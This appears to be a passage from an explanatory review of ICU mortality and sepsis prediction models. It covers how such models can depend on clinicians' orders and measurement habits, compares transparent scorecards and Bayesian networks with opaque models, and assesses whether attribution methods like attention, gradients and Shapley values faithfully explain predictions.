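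The result for end-stage renal disease is also uncertain, because only about 25 children in the test set would have had it and the difference could easily be chance. The LSTM with both kinds of input scored 0.880, lower than with indicators alone, even though it had more information. But indicators beat measurements for more than 20 other diagnoses, including septic shock and acute renal failure, and did much worse for others, such as seizure disorder.

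The experiment shows that the pattern of measurement contains enough information to predict many diagnoses, but not that the full LSTM relies on it. Measurements alone gave about 96% of the full model's improvement over the baseline and indicators alone gave 80%, so the information in the two must overlap a great deal. A very sick child has abnormal readings and also gets more tests, and a network given both could use either. To find out which it uses, researchers would have to hold a child's readings fixed, vary the indicators and measure how much the predictions change, but the paper reports no such test.

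### Predicting from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tried a similar experiment on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. They distinguished data that exist because of a clinician's decision from data that describe the patient's body. A doctor's order for a blood test in the middle of the night is the first kind of data. The test's result is the second kind, as is a routine measurement that every patient gets.

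The recurrent networks took as input a patient's demographic and admission details and the hospital's charges for the first calendar day. The charges for one heart attack patient included two tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, along with aspirin and a chest X-ray. The data contained no test results, vital signs or notes.

The billing networks predicted death in the hospital with an AUC of 0.89, long stays with 0.82 and readmission within 30 days with 0.71. Published models that used full records had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77. The comparison is loose because those models used data from different patients at two hospitals. It also somewhat favors the published models, which had a full 24 hours of data. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., the billing networks had only half an hour of charges.

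Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", that is, inferring what doctors suspect from what doctors do. They argue that a model should beat these scores before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two models can reach the same AUC in different ways, so a model that scores 0.89 may rely on blood pressure and lactate. The billing networks also didn't depend only on doctors' suspicions, since simpler models that used just demographic and admission details captured most of the published models' performance. Still, anyone who sees a high AUC for predicting hospital deaths has to consider that a model could achieve most of that performance without any measurements of the patient.

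### Sepsis predictions before anyone has acted

A model that depends on doctors' suspicions should do worse when it is given only data from before the doctors became suspicious. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, using 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Because records don't show when a doctor first suspected sepsis, the researchers used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion.

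In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. A study that counts every prediction made before the criteria were met will therefore include many made after doctors had begun to act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis.

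Kamran and colleagues also built a comparison model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits.

| Predictions counted | Epic model: AUC | Epic model: sepsis cases caught | Epic model: flagged patients who had sepsis | Comparison model: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | – |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
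| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

About 5% of all patients developed sepsis. Before doctors acted, then, a patient flagged by the model was no more likely to have sepsis than one picked at random.

Some of the decline would occur even if the model didn't rely on doctors' actions, because predicting earlier is harder and the record contains less data. Patients with sepsis typically had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. The comparison model's AUC fell by 0.09 when the data stopped earlier, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the Epic model depended on what doctors had already done. The estimate is rough because the two models also differed in other ways.

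The researchers also judged each hospitalization by its highest score before the cutoff. An early cutoff leaves fewer scores to choose from, which may help explain why the AUC fell below 0.5. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the model in clinical settings with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from data leakage, in which a model's input includes information that nobody had at the time of prediction. A lactate order already in the record is legitimate input, but it exists only if somebody was worried enough to place it. A leakage check would find nothing wrong with a model that relies on such orders, but the model could still fail on a ward where staff are slow to recognize sepsis,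 which is where a warning would help most.

Newer models don't necessarily have this weakness. Yang and colleagues cite a test of the second version of Epic's model that cut off the data at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The range of AUCs across health systems fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. It would have fallen much further if the model had depended mainly on those orders. The result doesn't prove that the model detected sepsis before the doctors did, because a worried doctor may monitor a patient more closely for hours before ordering anything, and that monitoring also leaves traces in the record.

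### Measurement habits in other hospitals

Hospitals differ in how they monitor patients, so a model that has learned one hospital's monitoring practices may predict less accurately elsewhere. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC database. The models predicted death in the hospital for patients still in the ICU after 48 hours. The first used mainly the latest value of each measurement. A second added trends and variability, and a third also added when and how often staff took the measurements.

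On later patients from the same hospital, trends raised the AUC from 0.849 to 0.870, and the timing of measurements raised it further to 0.876. At 204 other hospitals, trends raised the AUC from 0.790 to 0.819, but adding timing did not improve it further (0.818). When Pike gave each hospital equal weight instead of each patient, the model with timing did slightly worse than the one without.

When Pike trained models on patients from many hospitals, the timing of measurements improved predictions at hospitals left out of training and also in Boston. Timing helped even when the training set was no larger than the original 7,762 patients. Some habits, such as testing sicker patients more often, may be common to most hospitals, and a model may need data from several hospitals to distinguish them from local ones. The two databases also differ in other ways, so Pike can't be sure that the variety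 of hospitals was the cause.

Pike also deleted measurements from the records and reran the finished models, a test that comes closer than the indicators-only experiment to showing what a model relies on. Deleting the last 12 hours of measurements worsened predictions more than deleting the same number at random. The difference was over four times as large for the model with timing as for the model with only values and trends, measured by log loss, which penalizes giving a low probability to what actually happened. Because the deletions also removed information about the patients' bodies, the test can't completely isolate the effect of timing.

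When Pike kept only a quarter of the measurements, the advantage of including timing disappeared, but it returned after retraining on similarly sparse records. The retrained model then did worse on complete records. A hospital that changes how often its nurses chart vital signs could therefore worsen a model's predictions even if the patients stay the same.

Pike's models used engineered summaries. A network such as PULSE-ICU takes every event and its time as input, so it receives the same signal more directly. Its design doesn't prevent it from learning one hospital's routine.

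### What exposed the dependence on care

Researchers in these studies found the problem by comparing scores after they withheld part of the input, cut the data off early or moved the model to another hospital. None of them found it by tracing a network's internal calculations. This is good evidence for putting testing ahead of explanation. The tests worked equally well on an LSTM, a proprietary regression and a model built from billing data.

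An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the Epic model's weakness, since its AUC of 0.87 over the whole stay looks excellent. The weakness appeared only because Kamran and colleagues asked when doctors had first acted. They asked because they knew how hospitals treat sepsis, and they also knew that the model used antibiotics as an input.

Lipton and colleagues could remove the measurements and keep the indicators only because each input had a plain meaning, which is one part of what Lipton calls decomposability. Someone with only a network's internal summary of a patient, a list of about a thousand unnamed numbers, could not run the same experiment.

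Inspecting a model's weights would sometimes be quicker. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, so anyone with access to its weights could have checked how much an antibiotic order raised the score. That would have shown that the model used the order, which comparing AUCs can only suggest. But the weight alone would not have shown how often doctors acted before the model raised an alarm, which required comparing the times of the predictions and the orders.

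### When predictions change the care

A model that has learned from clinicians' decisions becomes less reliable when it starts to influence them. If the invented ICU adopts a model that uses lactate orders and then decides to test every patient on admission, an order no longer helps identify who is ill. The model still gives each patient with an order a 25% risk of death, although only 10% die.

A model can also influence its own input data indirectly, by changing what doctors do. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition. A normal result rules the condition out, but the model still predicts a high risk because she ordered the test. Puzzled, she departs from her usual practice to find out why. Any further tests she orders also enter the record, where they could raise the predicted risk again. The model has then caused a form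 of distribution shift, because the new data no longer resemble the data it was trained on.

Correct warnings can also bias the data used to retrain a model. If doctors respond to an alarm with effective treatment, more of the flagged patients survive. A model retrained on those records may learn that similar patients are at low risk, much as the pneumonia models did with asthma. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing a model's timing with the doctors' while its warnings are hidden from staff, because seeing a warning may change when staff recognize the illness.

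Lipton and colleagues accepted that this was dangerous. They warned that because their models learned from past care, using the predictions to choose treatments could make those predictions invalid. But they doubted that anyone could remove the influence of care from the data, and their own results supported that doubt. The LSTM without indicators did better when they filled gaps with zeros than when they repeated the last reading, while the simpler models did better with the last reading. They suspected that the LSTM had learned to treat a value of exactly zero as a sign that nobody had taken the measurement. Even a complete set of readings would still reflect care, since a patient's blood pressure may be normal only because of a drug.

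They also thought that learning from care was sometimes reasonable. Doctors often read a chart, notice which tests a colleague ordered and infer what the colleague was thinking. A model that does the same could help a hospital plan its staffing, which requires knowing how ill the patients are, but not before the doctors do. It is less suitable as an early warning or a second opinion.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also run one model on what doctors do and another on measurements of the patient's body, and investigate when the two disagree. In their example, the doctor's actions after a lung scan suggest low risk, but a model that analyzes the scan itself predicts high risk. Either the model has misread the image or the doctor has missed something. The comparison depends on keeping the second model free of the doctors' judgment. That is feasible with a scan but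 much harder with ICU records, because doctors influence which measurements exist and what they show.

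## Does a transparent model predict less well?

Some of the experiments on how far models depend on clinicians' decisions would have been unnecessary if people could have read the models. A hospital would have little reason to accept a black box if a readable model predicted equally well. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argues that readable models often do, and in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* she urges developers to build models that are transparent from the start.

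According to Grote's summary, Rudin thinks post hoc explanations often misdescribe the model. She denies that deep networks necessarily predict better, and says developers can narrow any gap by choosing the right variables and using better data. Rudin gives no single definition of an interpretable model, but says all such models obey some constraint, such as using few inputs or never lowering the predicted risk when a measurement gets worse.

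The claim that a transparent model can predict as well as an opaque one is most plausible for structured data, which are tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or lactate. Very different models often fit such a table about equally well, so a search among them has a fair chance of finding a simple one.

### Point scores built by a computer

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*. The paper's senior author, Rudin, is a proponent of the claim, so the test is not independent. The team's program, GroupFasterRisk, builds severity scores similar to SOFA directly from data.

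The researchers started with 49 variables that existing severity scores use, such as the lowest blood pressure in the first 24 hours. The program cuts each variable's range at several values, which produces a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lowest systolic pressure was 59 or less. It then fits a logistic regression to the answers, with one limit on the number of questions and another on the number of variables. By swapping questions in and out, it finds other models that fit almost as well. Finally, it turns the weights into whole numbers of points. If $S$ is a patient's total, the predicted risk is

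$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S + w_0)/m}}$$

where $w_0$ is a constant and $m$ sets how much each point counts.

The weights have to be rounded carefully. GroupFasterRisk tries several values of $m$ and rounds one weight at a time, choosing the integer that best preserves the fit. AutoScore, an earlier program, rescales the weights and rounds each to the nearest integer. Its scores consistently predicted less well than GroupFasterRisk's, and some had an AUC below 0.5, meaning that patients with higher scores were generally less likely to die.

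One of the smallest scorecards in the paper has five variables. The patient below is invented, but the points come from the card.

| First 24 hours | Patient | Range on the card | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest blood urea nitrogen (a kidney test) | 20 mg/dL | 15–23 | 2 |
| Lowest coma score | 10 | 8–12 | 3 |
| Urine output | 800 mL | 661–943 | 5 |
| Lowest systolic blood pressure | 65 mmHg | 59–69 | 5 |
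| Highest oxygen pressure in arterial blood | 150 mmHg | 365 or less | 3 |
| Total | | | 18 |

The card converts 18 points into a 23.6% risk of dying in the hospital. If the patient had passed two liters of urine, that row would add no points, so the total would be 13 and the risk 11.7%. The printed risks fit the formula with $w_0 = -25$ and $m$ just under 6, so each point raises the odds of death by about 18% and four points nearly double them. A nurse could do the sum in under a minute, which makes the card simulatable in Lipton's sense.

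A reader can also spot odd scoring. This card gives a fully alert patient slightly more points than a mildly drowsy one, which a doctor might question. Zhu and colleagues noticed a more serious error in their larger cards. Patients with a coma score of 3, the deepest coma, got fewer points than those with scores of 4 to 6, partly because the data contained fewer of them. The researchers added a rule that points could never fall as coma deepened. With this and similar rules for other variables, the 15-variable card's AUC at outside hospitals rose slightly, from 0.857 to 0.859. As with asthma, they could correct the error because they already knew how the risk should change.

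The cards also show where a score depends on care. The 15-variable version gives 9 points to patients on a ventilator and 12 to those who did not come in for elective surgery. Both facts partly reflect clinicians' decisions, and readers can see from the card that the score uses them, without running an experiment.

### How the cards compared

Zhu and colleagues trained the scorecards on 30,238 patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data and tested them on roughly 109,000 patients from the eICU database. They compared the scorecards with the older severity scores OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE.

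| Score | Variables | AUC in Boston | AUC in eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | – | 0.873 |

The new cards did better than older scores of similar size and came close to APACHE with far fewer variables. Going from 15 variables to 40 raised the AUC by 0.022 in Boston but only 0.005 elsewhere. Much of the added detail may therefore have been specific to Boston.

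The researchers report that the cards perform on par with black boxes, but in their comparison of machine learning methods, random forests, which average many decision trees, scored highest. The forests needed about a million parameters, while the cards used at most 82. The comparison did not include a deep network, so it can't show how the cards would compare with an LSTM or a transformer.

Two of the paper's other results are less favorable to the new cards. In the main comparison of calibration, only the new cards had been readjusted on a sample of 2,000 eICU patients. When the older scores got the same adjustment, OASIS was better calibrated than the 10-variable card among both men and women. The researchers also promote the program as a way to build cards for particular diseases, but a 40-variable card trained only on the 3,505 Boston patients with sepsis had an AUC of 0.696 for sepsis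 patients in eICU, compared with 0.794 for the general card and 0.734 for OASIS. They attribute the result to the small number of training patients, a problem that any hospital building its own card could face.

### One curve for each variable

Each variable on a scorecard contributes its points separately, which makes the card a simple kind of additive model. In general, an additive model computes

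$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

where each $f_k$ is a curve that the computer learns from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

A straight line fits some measurements badly. For example, very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, but a single weight can only make predicted risk rise or fall steadily with temperature. The 15-variable card scores temperature in steps instead, giving 23 points if the patient's highest temperature was 35.33°C or less, none if it was between 37.06 and 37.92°C, and 5 if it was above 38.56°C. A clinician can judge whether those steps make sense.

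Other additive models fit finer curves. The explainable boosting machine, which is similar to the model Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, builds each variable's curve from many small decision trees that use only that variable. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison it had on the order of a thousand parameters, too many to work through by hand. People can still inspect a plot for each variable, so the model is decomposable but not simulatable.

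As with regression weights, overlapping inputs make the curves harder to interpret. The curve for creatinine, another kidney test, can be flat even when kidney function matters, if the curve for urea nitrogen already accounts for it. An additive model also misses the effects of combinations of variables unless it includes terms for them.

### Bayesian networks for sepsis

A Bayesian network represents variables as nodes in a diagram, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. Every node has a table that lists the probability of each of its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. Clinicians can draw the arrows, a computer can learn them, or the two can be combined.

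*Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* works through an illustrative network. Before any tests, the patient has a 15% chance of sepsis. A fever and a high lactate raise it to 79%, and a high white cell count and high C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, later raise it to 96%. The first two findings multiply the odds of sepsis by about 21, and the next two multiply them by a little over 6. The network can make its first estimate before the other results arrive because it leaves out missing tests.

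In the example, the four findings depend only on sepsis, which makes the arithmetic easy but can exaggerate the evidence. Fever and C-reactive protein both rise with inflammation from other causes, so treating them as independent may count the same evidence twice. Some networks add arrows between findings to account for this overlap. A dynamic Bayesian network also adds arrows from one time step to the next, so a rising lactate can count for more than a single high value.

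Clinicians may also read the arrows as cause and effect, but arrows learned from data show statistical association. The paper therefore recommends that experts check every learned arrow.

The closest comparison comes from outside intensive care. SepsisFinder, a network of this kind, had an AUC of 0.95 across 55,655 hospital admissions, compared with 0.949 for a model built from boosted decision trees. It also gave earlier warnings than the boosted trees, on average 5.5 hours before staff gave antibiotics. In an ICU study, physicians designed a dynamic network that combined measurements with text from the notes to predict death among patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.91, higher than those of the usual severity scores.

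The other figures the paper collects don't show which method predicts better. A dynamic network reached 0.94 in 741 emergency patients, and a deep network reached 0.90 in 25,820 ICU patients. But the first study used a definition of sepsis that doctors have since abandoned, and the two studies predicted over different periods. The paper favors Bayesian networks but concedes that deep networks are better at modeling variables that change over time.

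Transparent models can also go through the trials that supporters of testing ask for. In the TREAT project, researchers randomly assigned hospital wards to use or not use a Bayesian network that recommended antibiotics. Patients received a suitable first antibiotic 73% of the time in the wards that used the network and 64% of the time in the others.

### Deep networks with readable parts

Scorecards, regressions and small decision trees have what Grote calls strong interpretability by design, meaning the whole model is simple. Moderate interpretability by design keeps a deep network but builds in parts that people can interpret. Grote thinks the moderate version is more promising for medicine, because simple models are unlikely to match deep networks on tasks where deep networks do extremely well.

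Grote's main example comes from radiology. Barnett and colleagues built a network that judges whether a breast lesion is cancerous by comparing parts of the scan with typical examples it has learned. Radiologists had outlined the edges of lesions in some training images to teach the network where to look. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that it is unclear how well an unconstrained network would have done, so the readable design's effect on accuracy is unknown. He also doubts that an explanation built into a network's last layers differs sharply from one that developers add afterwards.

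For ICU records, a natural version of this idea is a network with two parts. The first turns the patient's data into a few named clinical concepts, such as shock, kidney failure and respiratory failure. The second calculates the risk of death from those concepts alone. If the network wrongly indicates kidney failure, a doctor can correct the entry and see how the risk changes. The first part is still opaque, so the doctor can see that the network has classified the patient as being in shock, but not why.

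The value for a concept can also carry information about something else. The first part usually passes on a number between 0 and 1 for each concept instead of a yes or no. Suppose it gives 0.91 to patients in shock whom a priest has visited and 0.90 to other patients in shock. A doctor would read both numbers as "in shock". If the second part multiplies the number by 200, the difference of 0.01 adds 2 to the log odds of death, which makes the odds about seven times as high. The priest's visit then affects the prediction but is counted as part of shock.

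Developers can check for a leak by replacing the numbers with yes or no and measuring how much the AUC falls. A large fall would be a reason to suspect one, although part of the fall may have another cause, since 0.6 and 0.9 can express real differences in how certain the network is. Using only yes or no would close the leak, but the hospital would then have to accept the lower accuracy.

### First-day summaries, raw records and waveforms

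Rudin's claim suggests that transparent models should lose little accuracy when the inputs are summaries of the first day in the ICU, and more when the inputs are long series of raw measurements. The evidence supports these predictions only loosely.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026) found that XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, predicted much better than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.803 compared with 0.728. The models used about 40 inputs, mostly summaries of six vital signs, such as the mean, lowest and last heart rate, and no laboratory results. The data came from 51,598 adults in MIMIC-IV who were still alive and in the ICU after 24 hours, 10% of whom later died in the hospital.

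The researchers call their approach interpretable because they applied an attribution method to XGBoost after training. By Rudin's standard, XGBoost is still a black box, and logistic regression was the only transparent model in the comparison. It represented transparent models poorly because, apart from a squared term for age, it fitted a straight line to each input and could not easily capture risk that rises at both low and high values. An additive model might have narrowed the gap with XGBoost, but the researchers did not test one.

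The choice of inputs may matter as much as the choice of model. Zhu and colleagues' 10-variable card, which could include laboratory results, had an AUC of 0.813 in patients from the same hospital in earlier years. The two groups of patients differ, so this doesn't prove the card is better than XGBoost. But Zhu and colleagues also trained five machine learning methods on 14 variables that their program had picked, and all five predicted better than they did with the variables from OASIS. This supports Rudin's point that choosing variables carefully can make up for using a simpler model.

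Gradient boosting scored slightly higher than the deep networks that Uddin and colleagues tested on Boston patients with 48 hours of data. This suggests that deep learning was unnecessary for that task, but it does not show that a transparent model would have done as well. A boosted model adds up hundreds of trees, so nobody can follow it either.

With raw time series, the gap is not always large. In Lipton's 2016 comparison, an LSTM on hourly data beat a regression on engineered features by only 0.026 in micro AUC. Burkhart and colleagues' foundation model beat boosted trees by 0.017 within the same health system and by 0.070 in a different one. The larger difference is some evidence against Grote's expectation that constrained models perform more stably across hospitals, because the least readable model in the study held up best. It doesn't refute him, since boosted trees aren't a transparent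 model.

For waveforms, images and free text, even supporters of transparent models mostly accept that deep learning predicts better. The sepsis paper says that some tasks involving heart and brain recordings or written notes need data-driven methods to perform well, and that it would be unrealistic to give up accuracy solely for explanation. Much of the difference comes from the inputs. A scorecard can include whether blood pressure fell below 59, but a single voltage from a heart tracing means nothing without the thousands around it. Someone first has to turn the tracing into meaningful features, and if a deep network does that, the prediction still depends on an opaque step.

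Grote suggests a compromise in which researchers use complex models to discover useful patterns and then build simpler models around them. He mentions BagNets, image models that score small patches of a picture separately and add up the results. They came close to the best networks at recognizing objects in photographs. A similar model for heart tracings could show which seconds raised the predicted risk, although a doctor would still have to work out what was wrong in those seconds.

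### How much accuracy is worth giving up

A small difference in AUC can be unimportant in practice. In eICU, APACHE IVa's AUC was 0.014 higher than that of the 15-variable card. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, APACHE would rank about 14 more pairs correctly. To calculate it, the hospital would need 142 variables, some of which may be missing. Zhu and colleagues could not calculate APACHE for their Boston patients because the reason for admission was too hard to extract from the records.

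The ranking can also depend on the measure. The 40-variable card had a lower AUC than APACHE IVa but scored slightly higher (0.495 versus 0.489) on a measure that focuses on how many of the flagged patients die. Which model is more accurate therefore depends on how the hospital plans to use it.

That 40-variable card also shows that a transparent model can still be hard to check. It contains 80 cutoffs and may include both the highest and the lowest value of the same measurement. A computer would have to fill it in, and a doctor checking one patient's score would face a long list of overlapping items. The 15-variable card would be much easier to read, and its AUC outside Boston was only 0.005 lower.

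Karim and colleagues found a large difference between logistic regression and XGBoost. Their test set contained 1,068 patients who died. With a cutoff of 50%, logistic regression flagged 695 of them, along with 2,907 survivors. With a cutoff of 10%, XGBoost flagged about 780 of them and about 2,530 survivors. The cutoffs differ because the researchers gave deaths extra weight when training the regression, which inflated its predicted probabilities. XGBoost therefore found over 80 more of the patients who died and raised nearly 400 fewer false alarms. A hospital that wanted a readable model would have to accept much worse predictions, unless an additive model or a scorecard trained on the same data could recover most of the difference.

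## Do explanation methods report what the model computed?

A hospital that keeps an opaque model because it predicts better can still attach an explanation to each prediction. For ICU models, the explanation usually comes from an attribution method, which is applied to the finished model and scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. The scores might show that lactate at 3 a.m. raised a patient's predicted risk and that urine output lowered it. Before relying on the scores, a doctor needs to know whether they are faithful, meaning that they match what the model depends on. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how sensible the scores look to a clinician. For example, if a model relies on a priest's visit, a faithful explanation will include the visit and look strange to a clinician, who might find an incorrect explanation based only on blood tests more plausible.

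### Attention weights

Some networks calculate a kind of score before making their prediction. *DeepSOFA* (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) describes a recurrent network that predicts every hour whether a patient will die in the hospital, using 14 variables, nearly all of them from the SOFA score. After training on data from Boston, the network had an average AUC of 0.90 on 36,216 ICU stays in Florida, compared with 0.79 and 0.85 for two ways of predicting death from SOFA.

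DeepSOFA adds an attention step like a transformer's. At hour $t$ it averages the hidden states $h$ of every hour so far, giving each a weight $a$:

$$c_t = a_1h_1 + a_2h_2 + \dots + a_th_t$$

The prediction depends on this average, so the weights seem to show which hours mattered. For one patient who survived, the fifth hour after admission received the largest weight and kept it for the remaining seven hours of the stay. The researchers checked the charts for that hour and found that creatinine had fallen, while urine output and the coma score had risen. They inferred that these changes had contributed to the prediction.

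The researchers drew that inference themselves, because DeepSOFA assigns weights to hours, not variables. The weights cannot show whether the network responded to creatinine, blood pressure or a gap in the chart. Which hour influenced the prediction is also uncertain, since the hidden state for hour five also carries information from the four hours before it.

An hour with a large attention weight can still have a small effect on the prediction. Suppose hour five has a weight of 0.9 and a hidden state that would add 0.1 to the log odds of death at full weight. Hour nine has a weight of 0.1 and a hidden state that would add 4. Hour five then contributes 0.09 and hour nine contributes 0.4.

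Attention could still serve the aim Lipton calls informativeness by directing a busy doctor to an hour worth checking. Shickel and colleagues support the weights mainly by showing that they look sensible for a few example patients, which is evidence of plausibility.

### Gradients

The gradient score $\partial M / \partial x_i$ measures how much the prediction of a model $M$ would change if the input $x_i$ changed slightly. A computer can calculate this score for all the inputs at once.

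Slight changes can mislead. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 10 percentage points for each unit of lactate between 2 and 6 and then levels off. For a patient with a lactate of 8, the gradient is zero, because going from 8 to 8.1 changes nothing. Yet lactate has added 40 points to this patient's risk. A method called integrated gradients avoids the problem by starting from a reference value $x'$ and averaging the gradient on the way to the patient's actual value:

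$$\left(x_i - x'_i\right)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The path from a reference of 2 to 8 is six units long. The gradient is 10 points per unit for the first four units and zero for the last two, so it averages about 6.7 points per unit. Multiplying that average by six units gives the full 40 points.

The plain gradient suits the narrower question of how easily a small error in a reading could change the prediction. Neither version can establish a cause, which is another of Lipton's aims, because both describe only how the model's prediction changes with its inputs.

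### Deleting inputs

A more direct approach is to remove an input, run the model again and record the change in the prediction. This can miss inputs that duplicate each other. Suppose creatinine and urea nitrogen both reveal kidney failure, and a model predicts a 40% risk when it has either or both and 10% when it has neither. Deleting either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so each gets a score of zero, although deleting both lowers the predicted risk by 30 percentage points.

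Learned masks are used to find groups of inputs instead. In *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019) applied them to an LSTM with 398 inputs per hour, using data from 9,855 stays at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. For each child, an algorithm looks for a set of inputs whose removal takes away the evidence for death. The mask either keeps an input or removes it completely, so the researchers can compare inputs as different as a drug dose and a heart rate.

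Removing an input meant setting it to zero, so the researchers had to decide what zero should represent. They recoded the data so that the first entry for each variable is its difference from the ICU average and each later entry is the change since the previous hour. Suppose a child's heart rate starts 20 beats above average, stays there for an hour and then rises by 15. Ignoring the rescaling, the entries are 20, 0 and 15. Changing the 15 to zero describes a child whose heart rate stayed 20 beats above average.

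Ho and colleagues also hoped to expose shortcuts. If doctors give a certain drug only when they withdraw life support, a model may learn to treat the drug as a predictor of death, and a mask that highlights the drug would alert the developers. Deletion could help with transferability, because such a model would fail in a hospital that used the drug differently. Developers could also check fairness by deleting a patient's recorded race and seeing whether the prediction changes, though a model may still infer race from other inputs.

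### Shapley values

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit among inputs that work together. It treats the inputs as members of a team and measures how much the result changes when each one joins. The change depends on who has already joined, so the formula averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

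Here $N$ is the full set of $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are present.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk as 0.10 when given neither lactate nor blood pressure, 0.30 with lactate alone, 0.20 with blood pressure alone, and 0.50 with both.

| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
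| Blood pressure first | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two scores add up to 0.40, the rise from 0.10 to 0.50. Deleting one input at a time from the full record would give lactate 0.30 and blood pressure 0.20, for a total of 0.50. This total is too high because the two readings add 0.10 more together than they do separately, and deletion counts that extra 0.10 twice, while the Shapley value splits it between them.

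Two inputs have only two orders, but the calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. *ISeeU* (Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, 2019) used 22 variables over 48 hours, or 1,056 inputs, and the number of groups to try has more than 300 digits. It therefore used an approximation called DeepLIFT, which compares the network's output for the patient with its output for a reference patient, then passes the difference backward through the layers until every input has a share. *ISeeU2* (2020) did the same for nursing notes and coloured each word by its score.

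The first network had an AUC of 0.87 on patients from the Boston database. It gave one 20-year-old a 58% risk of death, and the patient died. According to the explanation, the coma score greatly raised the predicted risk and the patient's youth lowered it, which clinicians would find reasonable.

The hourly scores are harder to interpret. The network receives fixed facts, such as the type of admission, as 48 identical copies, one for each hour. The copies got different scores, sometimes with opposite signs. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez attribute this to interactions between inputs, which may be an accurate account of the network's arithmetic. But a doctor can't use the information that an operation before admission pointed to survival at one hour and to death at another. Adding up the copies' scores gives a simpler total but can hide effects that cancel out.

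Scores that add up to the prediction could help a doctor avoid counting the same sign twice when she combines the prediction with her own observations. This is also informativeness in Lipton's sense, and it requires the scores to be faithful.

### What counts as absent

Deletion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all compare a patient with the same patient with an input absent, and whoever uses these methods must define "absent". Suppose a model adds 10 percentage points of risk for each unit of lactate and predicts a 50% risk for a patient whose lactate is 4. The model also has an input that indicates whether lactate is missing, and it predicts a 15% risk for this patient if nobody ordered the test.

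| What replaces the lactate of 4 | Predicted risk | Score for lactate |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy value of 1 | 20% | +30 points |
| The ICU average of 2.5 | 35% | +15 points |
| The patient's previous reading of 4.2 | 52% | −2 points |
| No test on record | 15% | +35 points |

None of these scores is a mistake. The first explains why the patient's risk is higher than it would be with healthy lactate, and the third explains why the risk has fallen slightly since the previous reading. The fourth combines the effect of the test result with the effect of the worry that led a doctor to order the test. A doctor who sees only "lactate: +35" cannot separate the two.

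In ISeeU, about 98% of the hourly bilirubin values were missing, and the researchers filled them in. If staff had never measured a variable during the stay, the network usually received the average value. The researchers also used the average as DeepLIFT's reference value, which represents absence. DeepLIFT multiplies each input's difference from the reference by a factor, so a variable filled in with the average always gets a score of zero. If the network had learned to recognize these filled-in values, as Lipton and colleagues suspected of their LSTM, its explanations could not reveal it.

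### How researchers test faithfulness

Nobody has a definitive list of what a network depends on, so explanations can't be checked against one. Ho and colleagues conclude that evaluating explanations is inherently qualitative and has to rely on clinical experience. This amounts to judging plausibility, so clinicians would give a low rating to an explanation that correctly showed the network relying on an absurd pattern.

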